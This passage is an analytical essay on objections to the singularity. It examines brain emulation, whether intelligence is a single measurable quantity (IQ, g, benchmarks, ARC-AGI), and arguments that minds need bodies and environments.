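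The estimated cost of mapping a brain has fallen sharply. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain for a connectome would cost 200 to 300 million dollars. Human proofreading would add 7 to 21 billion, and the work could take 17 years. The essay now estimates that the same map could be made in about five years for 100 million dollars. The savings would come from a gel that swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the fibres, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and AI software that does the proofreading. Nobody has yet built the map at that price. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so mapping it at the same cost per neuron would still take more than 100 billion dollars. The essay nevertheless describes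 it as plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades.

Brain simulation has a more mixed record. The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. He became the first leader of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about 600 million euros. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's aims and management, and he lost his leading role the following year. The project produced brain atlases, models of parts of the brain and a shared computing platform, but no simulation of a whole human brain.

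Computing power was only part of the difficulty. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of a mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its builders, at the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions, used databases of cell types and connections between regions, so the simulation represents a typical mouse cortex. Whole brain emulation is more demanding because it has to copy a particular animal's wiring.

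The boldest claim to have done that came in March 2026, when the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company connected a simulation of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual fly body in a physics simulator. Eon says, in an account reposted by Human Progress as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, that the emulated brain's circuits drive the behaviour and that the underlying brain model predicts motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy.

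That brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and Троицкий вариант — Наука separates what they measured from what they assumed. The connectome supplied the wiring and the number of contacts between each pair of neurons. Machine-learning software predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and hence whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. In the model, every neuron accumulates input, fires at a threshold and resets. All neurons share the same thresholds and time constants because nobody can measure these cell by cell. The connectome also does not record how connections change with learning, or how chemicals such as octopamine alter the behaviour of whole circuits.

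When Shiu's team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through several steps to the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The researchers then tested the model's predictions in living flies, using light to activate the neurons it had identified. Some predictions were correct and others were not. This is evidence that wiring alone can explain some behaviour, even when the neurons are modelled crudely. But the model is far from a copy of a fly, and participants in *Trym Braathen's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded from Eon's own technical post that the system isn't a whole brain emulation.

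Human neurons may need to be modeled in much more detail. ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine* cites researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who needed five to eight layers to train an artificial neural network to imitate one simulated neuron. The result suggests that accurate emulation would require more computation. It does not show that intelligence depends on all of that detail, since a faithful copy must also reproduce features that contribute nothing to thought.

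### Data without understanding

Neuroscientists now collect data rapidly, but it is unclear whether their understanding is growing as fast. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that ran early video games, and treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as its behaviours. They had the complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor without error, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

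Jonas and Kording then applied standard neuroscience techniques to the chip. They disabled each transistor in turn, because neuroscientists often infer what a brain region does from what an animal can't do without it. Some transistors proved necessary for only one of the three games. Such a transistor performs an elementary operation that happens to matter for that game, so it would be a mistake to call one "the *Donkey Kong* transistor". They also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, and for statistical patterns across the whole chip. These analyses found real structure, including traces of the chip's clock, but did not reveal how the processor works through its registers, arithmetic unit and sequence of instructions.

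The experiment supports Allen and Greaves on an important point, because complete data did not produce an explanation. But the analogy is limited, since engineers designed the 6502 to a logical plan, while a brain learns and tolerates damage, which may make statistical methods work better on it. Jonas and Kording also did not show that better methods are impossible. On the other hand, a brain may be harder to experiment on than their chip. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, considers the possibility that a full causal account of behaviour would require recording a large fraction of the brain's neurons individually while stimulating another large set. Physics might rule this out if light were the only way to do both.

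One response is to let a machine learn the brain's behaviour from data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Even if the plan succeeds, the researchers may have a second system whose behaviour they can predict but not explain.

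### Capable machines without a theory of the brain

Allen and Greaves's argument also depends on the premise that nobody can write the crucial software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They expected the same brake to slow their third route, building an equivalent from scratch. Progress since 2011 has weakened this premise. Developers trained large neural networks on text, images and code, and the networks became highly capable at language, mathematics and programming, although neuroscientists still had no theory of how brains do these things.

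Those networks did borrow from neuroscience. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces them to the perceptron of 1958, which learned to predict whether the next hole in a punched card would fall on the left or the right. But the perceptron's "neurons" were simple nodes, while real neurons are living cells with DNA and internal structures. Borrowing this loosely from the brain did not require a map of it or an account of human thought.

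In a 2010 post, Novella agreed that information technology was improving exponentially but argued that some problems get exponentially harder, so that each further 1 per cent of improvement might be ten times as hard to achieve as the last. His example was speech recognition, where accuracy had reached diminishing returns. Within a few years, neural networks trained on large collections of recordings had greatly reduced error rates, and speech recognition became an ordinary feature of phones. The diminishing returns had applied to one family of methods, and a different family overcame them without anyone first working out how people understand speech.

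Kurzweil, too, had expected AI to depend more on brain research than it did. In 2001 he wrote that researchers would reach human levels of intelligence by integrating insights from reverse-engineering hundreds of brain regions. By 2011 he acknowledged that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into the brain, but he still wanted to use the brain's methods as a guide.

A defender of Allen and Greaves can answer that no machine has yet started a singularity, and that the last steps may require the theory that earlier steps did not need. That is possible, but it is a weaker claim than the original, and it needs a reason why training would stop working at that point. The brain's complexity alone is not such a reason, because machines need not copy brains. The objection still counts against forecasts that rely on whole brain emulation, including one of Chalmers's two arguments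 that AI will arrive, and against predictions of a finished science of the mind by a given date.

### The possibility of a simple learning method

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, uses neuroscience to argue the opposite. In *Foom & Doom* (2025) ("foom" is slang for a very fast rise in machine intelligence), he doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence and expects a different kind of system to do so. He argues that the brain contains a fairly simple and very powerful learning method, which nobody has yet discovered. His main evidence is the range of what people have worked out. Evolution could not have prepared human brains for quantum mechanics or space flight, so he concludes that people must have used the same general method to learn both.

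If Byrnes is right, most of an adult brain's complexity comes from learning, so researchers would need to understand only the learning method, which existing chips could run. Because the brain is hard to understand, progress might look slow for years and then become very sudden. Byrnes guesses that after a system using this method first does something impressive, researchers might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence.

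The small genome and the cortex's fairly uniform six-layer structure fit this picture. But *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, from CBMM, a centre for brain research at MIT, challenges the inference from a uniform structure to a uniform method. It notes that neuroscientists have searched widely for a single computation repeated across the cortex and still do not agree on what it might be. It also finds little evidence that a uniform system can handle abstract and symbolic tasks such as language, and points out that gene expression differs across the cortex. Language models have since weakened the second point, because they handle language with many nearly identical layers. The lack of agreement and the differences in gene expression count against Byrnes's view as much as against Kurzweil's billion modules.

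For machine ability to rise as suddenly as Byrnes forecasts, the method would have to be simple and also perform unimpressively until researchers had nearly all of it right. If partial versions worked fairly well, developers would build and sell them, and machine ability would rise in steps, as it has with neural networks so far. The forecast of a sudden rise could therefore be wrong even if Byrnes is right about what the cortex does.

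## The objection that intelligence is not a single quantity

Byrnes's forecast relies on a general learning method that would make machines better at almost everything. Some critics of the singularity doubt that intelligence can increase in general, because they think minds have many abilities in different mixtures and can't be ranked on a single scale. If so, machines could become far better at particular tasks, but they would have no overall level of intelligence that could increase explosively.

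Chollet made this objection in a 2017 essay, first titled *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* and later *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because every mind specialises in the problems it faces. A human mind is specialised for human life, as an octopus's is for the life of an octopus. He also cited the mind's dependence on a body and a culture, and what he saw as the linear pace of science.

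### Minds without a ladder

Kelly's Wired essay *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) compares the idea of rising intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with fish near the bottom and people at the top. Biologists have abandoned that ladder because every living species has been evolving for equally long. Kelly sees no scientific evidence that animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas can be ranked by intelligence. Squirrels remember for years where they hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but other parts of their thinking are weaker than ours. He expects AI to bring a "Cambrian explosion" of new kinds of mind, many of them better than people in some ways but none better in every way.

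Kelly argues partly from design trade-offs, which he says prevent a general-purpose mind from outperforming specialised ones. He points out that no single machine since the industrial revolution does everything better than an average person. But a trade-off limits what designers can do with fixed resources, and a machine's owners can add more. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go, and beat leading specialised programs at all three. It had to train separately for each game, so only the learning method was general. The industrial comparison may also help Kelly's opponents, because machines transformed the economy without any one of them doing everything.

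The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the objection more precise. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. These are numerous, and there is no correct way to list or weight them. Suppose one system scores 90 at mathematics and 20 at handling objects, while another scores 60 at both. With equal weights, the second leads 60 to 55. If mathematics counts double, the first leads by about 67 to 60. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that an exponential curve of intelligence needs an axis, so without a ranking of minds, intelligence itself can't grow exponentially.

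This argument works only when each system is better than the other at something. If a new system does at least as well as an old one on every task, and better on some, it ranks higher under any positive weights. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others can't. A squirrel and an octopus may have no ranking, but each machine in a long series could still be better than the last in every respect. How much the objection matters therefore depends on how often new machines are worse than older ones at some tasks.

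Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have very uneven abilities. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it mixes superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns. An image classifier may recognise objects in a huge range of conditions yet mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes these as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor one excellent score is enough to judge a system's general ability. On their view, an uneven system can still be powerful, and people might overlook its intelligence because its way of thinking is unfamiliar.

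### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet claimed that the no-free-lunch theorem supports his view that intelligence is always specialised. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the theorem for search methods in 1997. It states that no method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Wolpert had already proved similar results for learning.

A small example shows why. There are eight possible sequences of three bits. A predictor sees the first two bits and has to guess the third. The table compares a rule that repeats the second bit, one that guesses its opposite, and one that always guesses 1.

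| Sequence | Repeat | Switch | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 001 | wrong | right | right |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 011 | right | wrong | right |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 101 | wrong | right | right |
| 110 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 111 | right | wrong | right |
| **Total right** | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

No rule that guesses the last bit of a three-bit sequence from the first two can be right for more than half of all such sequences. Each opening pair begins exactly two sequences, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other.

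The result depends on counting all eight sequences equally. Suppose the world never produces the two alternating sequences, 010 and 101. The rule that repeats is then right in four of the remaining six cases, the rule that always guesses 1 in three, and the rule that switches in only two. Even this slight regularity makes some predictors better than others.

Yudkowsky makes this point in the reply that MIRI published, using Laplace's rule of succession. Imagine a coin that may be biased, and suppose that every possible bias is equally likely at the start. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability that the next toss comes up heads is

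(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is about two thirds. But if every sequence of tosses were equally likely, as the theorem's average assumes, a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss, and the probability of tails would still be 1/2.

Yudkowsky then compares methods of prediction by how many kinds of pattern they can handle. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for one coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it can also learn that another coin comes up heads only 7 per cent of the time. A person can notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule can't do. The broadest method is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers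 every computable pattern and favours simple ones, though no real computer could carry it out. These broader methods would do slightly worse in a world without patterns, but the real world does contain patterns.

This answers the argument from the theorem. Humans can work on the Moon, where an octopus can't, because the regularities people have learned on Earth still hold there. But Yudkowsky has not shown that generality is a quantity. He ranks methods informally, with each handling more patterns than the last, and gives no numbers for the distances between them. A forecaster can use this ranking to argue that machines could be more general than people, but it doesn't support the claim that they will become a thousand times more intelligent.

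### The general factor in human tests

The best evidence for a single scale comes from tests on people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject or mental test tended to do well in others, and psychologists have found the same pattern ever since. The general factor, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for much of this correlation. In the simplest model, the score of person *i* on test *j* is

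*x*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *g*ᵢ is the person's position on the general factor, *λ*ⱼ is how strongly the test depends on it, and *e*ᵢⱼ covers everything else, including particular talents and luck. On a broad set of tests, *g* typically accounts for something like 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people.

Scores on tests of language, logic and spatial reasoning correlate quite well, which is a problem for anyone who treats human abilities as unrelated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that intellectual skills correlate poorly, and they draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several distinct intelligences and put these three abilities in separate categories. But a person can have many abilities and still have a general tendency to be better or worse at them.

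The correlations do not show that *g* is one thing in the brain. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on a large sample of small, independent abilities. Any two tests would share some of these abilities, so their scores would rise together without a single underlying ability. Participants in a discussion thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten compare intelligence with physical strength. Different measures of strength correlate, and it makes sense to call one person stronger than another, though strength depends on many muscles. One participant asks why someone who doesn't believe in *g* as an abstract entity couldn't still use the concept, and there seems to be no good reason they couldn't.

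A more serious limitation is that *g* describes differences between people, not the abilities they share. Nearly everyone can pick out a cup on a crowded table, so this skill contributes little to differences in test scores, even though programmers found it extremely hard to reproduce. Correlations found within one species also may not hold in a machine with a different design. Language models have beaten the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reasonably deny that this alone makes them as capable as people in general.

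IQ scores are also unsuitable for measuring an explosion. Testers set the average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation at 15 points, so a score records a person's standing in a population. Someone with an IQ of 145 scores higher than all but about one person in 740, but that doesn't mean they are 45 per cent more intelligent than average. In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the computer scientist Boaz Barak predicted that an algorithm would soon reach an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is. A score of 300 would be more than 13 standard deviations above average, far beyond any rank that testers could establish by comparing people.

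### High IQ and achievement

Long-term studies of gifted children only partly support Chollet's claim that people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve proportionately more. In 1921 Lewis Terman began a study of more than 1,500 Californian children, most of them with IQs of 140 or above. Many had successful professional careers, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys whose scores were too low for the study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did. A score above Terman's cut-off was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for the greatest achievements.

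The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley started in 1971, gave university entrance exams to children of about 12 or 13. In *Who Rises to the Top?* (2013), Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow followed 320 participants who had scored in roughly the top one in 10,000 at mathematical or verbal reasoning. By the age of 38, 44 per cent had doctorates, compared with about 2 per cent of Americans. Other reports from the study found that even within the top 1 per cent, those in the highest quarter later produced more publications and patents than those in the lowest. So extra ability still matters above a moderately high level. But ambition, family support and schooling also differ between these groups, and the correlations can't fully separate their effects from those of ability.

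Chollet could accept these findings, since he denied only that achievement rises in proportion to intelligence. But judging proportion requires a scale on which one person can have twice as much intelligence as another, and IQ isn't one. Chollet himself thinks no such scale exists. If he is right, he can't use IQ scores to show that intelligence brings disproportionately little power.

Yudkowsky replies, as in his argument about chimpanzees, that people are too alike to settle the matter, because they are all "the same make and model of car". Nobody has observed a person whose brain is a hundred times the normal size or runs a million times faster. He can easily imagine a world in which such a mind would achieve enormous things while von Neumann achieved exactly what he did in ours. Von Neumann's life is therefore poor evidence about whether we live in that world. The gifted-child studies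 are also weak evidence for either side, because a trend among people doesn't show what happens far outside the human range.

Barak agrees with Chollet that people who changed history usually had more than intelligence, and mentions the sad life of the child prodigy William James Sidis. But he adds that science would advance faster if someone could simulate a large population of average people at high speed. This possibility would remain even if Chollet were completely right about exceptional individuals, because it doesn't require anyone to have a record IQ.

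### One dimension in AI benchmarks

Researchers can look for a general factor in machines by testing many models on many benchmarks. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that three statistical dimensions accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in scores on standard benchmarks, and that the first accounted for most of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found one dominant dimension in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), plus a second that set Anthropic's Claude models apart. These models were better at long tasks with software tools, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their general level would predict.

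Epoch's Capabilities Index turns the dominant dimension into a number. It assumes that the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all these values together from the scores. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

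We can use the index to rank models, but not to determine whether intelligence is growing exponentially. Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It could have added 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty without changing any predicted score, so GPT-5 is not 15 per cent more intelligent than the older model in any useful sense. Equal rises in *C* also multiply the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the same factor, so a steady trend on the index is linear growth in capability and exponential growth in the odds of success.

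This ambiguity lies behind an exchange between Kelly and Kurzweil. Kelly asked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, and Kurzweil answered that it improves by levels, each requiring an exponential increase in computation and complexity. Kelly took that as nearly the opposite of an explosion. Kurzweil did concede that the inputs must grow exponentially, but whether adding one level at a time is slow depends on what each level enables a machine to do.

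Benchmark scores may also be correlated because developers who spend more on computing and data tend to improve every skill at once. One dimension could then account for most of the variation in scores even if the skills had little else in common. Developers also try to improve on many of the same benchmarks, which tend to cover tasks that current models can at least attempt, so an index built from them may miss large weaknesses.

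Some of those weaknesses persist in late 2026. In Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100. It excelled at tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor, and all nine models steered the robot around packages in a warehouse without error. None of the models put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they placed only five dishes in the rack.

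Some of this weakness comes from outside the models. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, new control software raised GPT-6 Astra's success at standing bottles upright from five attempts in ten to all ten, with no change to the model. But the unevenness also appears outside robotics. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many respects. If he is right, a company's newer model can be worse than the last in some ways, and whether it is better overall depends on what its users need.

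### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet did not remain content to deny that general intelligence exists. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A chess program may have great skill because its designers gave it expert knowledge or millions of practice games. On his definition that says little about its intelligence, which depends on how much skill it gains from how little. Very roughly, for a given level of skill,

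intelligence ∝ difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over a range of tasks. "Difficulty of generalisation" means how far the new problems differ from what the system has already met. The choice of tasks still affects the result, so the definition does not produce a universal scale. Chollet uses the range of human skills as his reference.

François Chollet compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, to test intelligence in this sense. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees a few examples of coloured grids that change according to an unstated rule, and has to apply the rule to a new grid. Language models grew enormously without improving much at this. GPT-4.5 got about 10 per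 cent right, while people scored above 95. OpenAI then adapted its o3 model to use more computation on each new problem, and a specialised version matched human performance. Chollet accepted this as a major shift. But in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he calls ARC-AGI-1 the "most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible", so he regards passing it as evidence of only some ability to adapt.

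The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026. It consists of 135 small, game-like environments with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each environment, the human standard is the second-best of ten first-time players. To score a system on a level, the human's number of actions is divided by the system's, and the result is squared and capped at 100 per cent. A system that takes 100 actions where the human took ten therefore gets 1 per cent. People had solved every environment, but the best of the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 per cent.

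A score can also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Claude Opus 4.6, given strategies that people had written for one known environment, scored 97.1 per cent there and zero on an unfamiliar one. Chollet argued that a truly general system shouldn't need task-specific help, since ordinary people don't.

OpenAI raised a different complaint in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol model had, by the company's account, solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, but did badly at these simple games. OpenAI found that the scores tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. Unlike the help that Chollet criticised, neither setting contains advice about any game.

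ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model from September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long conversations. The test cost about $26,000 to run with the first harness and $19,000 with the second. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

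The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, still a very large increase. Because of the squared formula, Astra would score 62.7 per cent if it needed about 26 per cent more actions than the strong human player on every level, so the score is not the percentage of games it solved.

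These results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI can only repeat familiar skills. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the success impressive but expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. The test also differs from Chollet's definition because its score counts actions within each game but not the vast amount of text and practice used to train the model. Astra could learn a new game efficiently and still have needed far more experience than a person to gain that ability.

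In the spring of 2026, before Astra's results, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports. The best Standard score then rose from below 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in less than six months, which was real progress by his standard. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop, still declined to call Astra AGI, and Knoop said they lacked the evidence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

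Chollet has partly moved away from his 2017 claim that general intelligence doesn't exist. He now measures progress towards it, and his research company, Ndea, is trying to build systems that invent solutions to new problems and speed up science. Neither commits him to believing in an intelligence explosion, because he can consistently hold that machines will learn as efficiently as people and that their progress will still depend on everything around them.

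### Whether an explosion needs a scale

Some versions of the forecast need a single scale of intelligence. Claims that machines will be a billion times more intelligent than people, or that intelligence will double every few years, have no clear meaning without one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument succeeds against these versions. It also weakens Bostrom's picture of AI passing through a human level as it improves, since an uneven system could be far above people in some respects while still below them in others.

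A runaway increase in intelligence doesn't require a single scale for all minds. The second version of Chalmers's argument needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, and the obvious candidate is skill at AI research, which researchers can measure by results such as how much computing a new method saves. A machine could excel at this research and still be very bad at laundry. Kelly may be right that such a machine isn't "smarter than humans" in every sense, but that would not slow the increase. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about octopuses, which do some things better than people but haven't built nuclear weapons.

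AI research takes several abilities, such as choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and judging whether a result is real. A machine that is weak at one of these may have to wait for people. Suppose machines do 80 per cent of the work a hundred times faster, while people do the other 20 per cent at the old speed and neither can proceed without the other. The whole job then takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of the original time, so it goes less than five times faster. Uneven abilities could therefore hold back an intelligence explosion even when the machine's average ability is very high.

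In August 2026, people still chose research goals, checked results and ran the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), although Anthropic expected that its Claude models could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, thezvi) reported that in November OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to have crossed the High threshold for self-improvement in its safety framework, the first of its publicly released models to do so. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own model, and crossing the threshold doesn't mean the model can run the whole research process alone. But self-improvement is the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and poor performance at physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher does little to offset progress in it.

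An intelligence explosion confined to AI research would change the wider world only if the resulting systems were also good at other things. Skill at chess does little to help a machine with medicine, but skill at AI research can produce new systems, including specialised ones for tasks that the researcher itself can't do. For example, a language model that can't load a washing machine might design a controller for a robot that can. How quickly it could do this would depend on how much of the necessary knowledge it could get from existing data and simulations rather than from a robot handling real clothes.

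## The objection that a mind needs a body and a setting

A robot that handles real clothes gets information that a description of laundry leaves out. When it moves and the cloth slips, the robot has to adjust its grip. Supporters of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body that acts in an environment, hold that all intelligence grows out of this kind of physical interaction. If they are right, a machine's trouble with laundry reflects a limit on its intelligence in general, and a system that improved only its own software would soon make little further progress.

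### The loop between brain and world

Heylighen made this case in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), his commentary on Chalmers's argument. The title refers to a thought experiment about a brain kept in a tank without a body. Heylighen held that a mind is part of a loop in which an animal acts, senses what has changed, and chooses its next action accordingly. He thought so much information flows through this loop that intelligence can't develop in a closed system. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain.

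If a mind is a loop between brain, body and environment, improving the brain alone gains little. A cook who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the oven. Chollet compared this to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't raise output if everything else stays the same. He concluded that intelligence can expand only if a mind, its senses and limbs, and its environment develop together.

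Chalmers replied that engineers could build in a body and a culture, or emulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings, though the second option would take more computing power than emulating the brain alone. In a rough timetable for emulation, he allowed an extra century for embodiment and interaction with the environment. A delay of that length hardly matters to a forecast of centuries, but it would rule out Kurzweil's date if emulation were the only route to AI. Heylighen had also argued that values require a rich environment, and that a lack of values could slow an intelligence explosion. Chalmers answered that an AI in a rich environment would not have this problem.

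### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been making a related objection since the 1960s. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver follows a rule that says at what speed to change gear, while an expert goes by the sound and feel of the car and usually can't state a rule. The brothers also reported a test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan had five seconds for each move while adding numbers read to him at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, so he can't have relied much on deliberate reasoning. Dreyfus concluded that programmers could not reproduce expertise by collecting experts' rules, because experts do not work from rules.

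His criticism was effective against the AI of his day, which consisted largely of hand-written rules and often failed outside narrow limits. It is much weaker against neural networks, which learn a skill from examples without anyone writing down its rules. Deep Blue had already shown that a machine can match a human skill by different means when it beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 using massive search and no human-like intuition.

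In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus argued that a neural network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared something like our bodies and needs. The lack of these may explain some of the odd mistakes that image classifiers make. But a machine that generalises differently from people does not always generalise worse, and the difference may not matter in chess or programming.

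### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet's 2017 essay imagined a newly made human brain in an octopus's body on the sea floor. He thought human brains are built to expect grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes in a moving head, and that without such a body the brain might never learn to control its eight limbs. A repost of *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) predicts that the brain would probably die quickly, and adds that this built-in specialisation may extend to social behaviour, language and common sense.

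Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI separates two possibilities. The brain's movement areas might be like a rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance and can't learn otherwise. Or they might be like Laplace's rule after it has already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, which also gives 73 per cent but can change. Suppose the coin really comes up heads 7 per cent of the time. After a thousand more tosses, 70 of them heads, the estimate becomes

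(72 + 70 + 1) / (98 + 1,000 + 2) = 143 / 1,100 = 0.13.

After 10,000 tosses it would be just under 0.08. Strong expectations slow learning but don't prevent it. The delay depends on how strong the expectations are and how fast new experience arrives.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the example matters much. He argues that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, or could train a program to do it. He asks why it would be important if an AI needed three days to master an octopus's body. This is a good answer to the claim that a mind can work only in the body it evolved for. But it doesn't show that three days would be enough, and for real robots the amount of practice matters a great deal.

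### Held and Hein's kittens

The best-known evidence that perception depends on action comes from an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens in darkness until they were strong enough to use a small carousel inside a striped cylinder. One kitten in each pair could walk around while the other rode in a gondola, and a linkage copied the walking kitten's movements so that both saw much the same changing pattern of stripes. The training lasted three hours a day, and most of the pairs spent the rest of the time in darkness.

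Held and Hein then put each kitten on a board above a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath it on one side and far beneath it on the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 trials. The passive kittens showed no clear preference and didn't stretch out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface. Held and Hein concluded that kittens need to see the effects of their own movements to develop visually guided movement. But the passive kittens caught up within days once they could run about in the light.

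In a later experiment by Hein and colleagues, each kitten saw with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The kittens passed the tests with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other, which makes it unlikely that the passive kittens in the original study were just too timid to move. Other researchers had trouble replicating the 1963 result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave kittens that couldn't walk something interesting to watch, toy cars racing on a track. These kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, so attention may have mattered more than walking.

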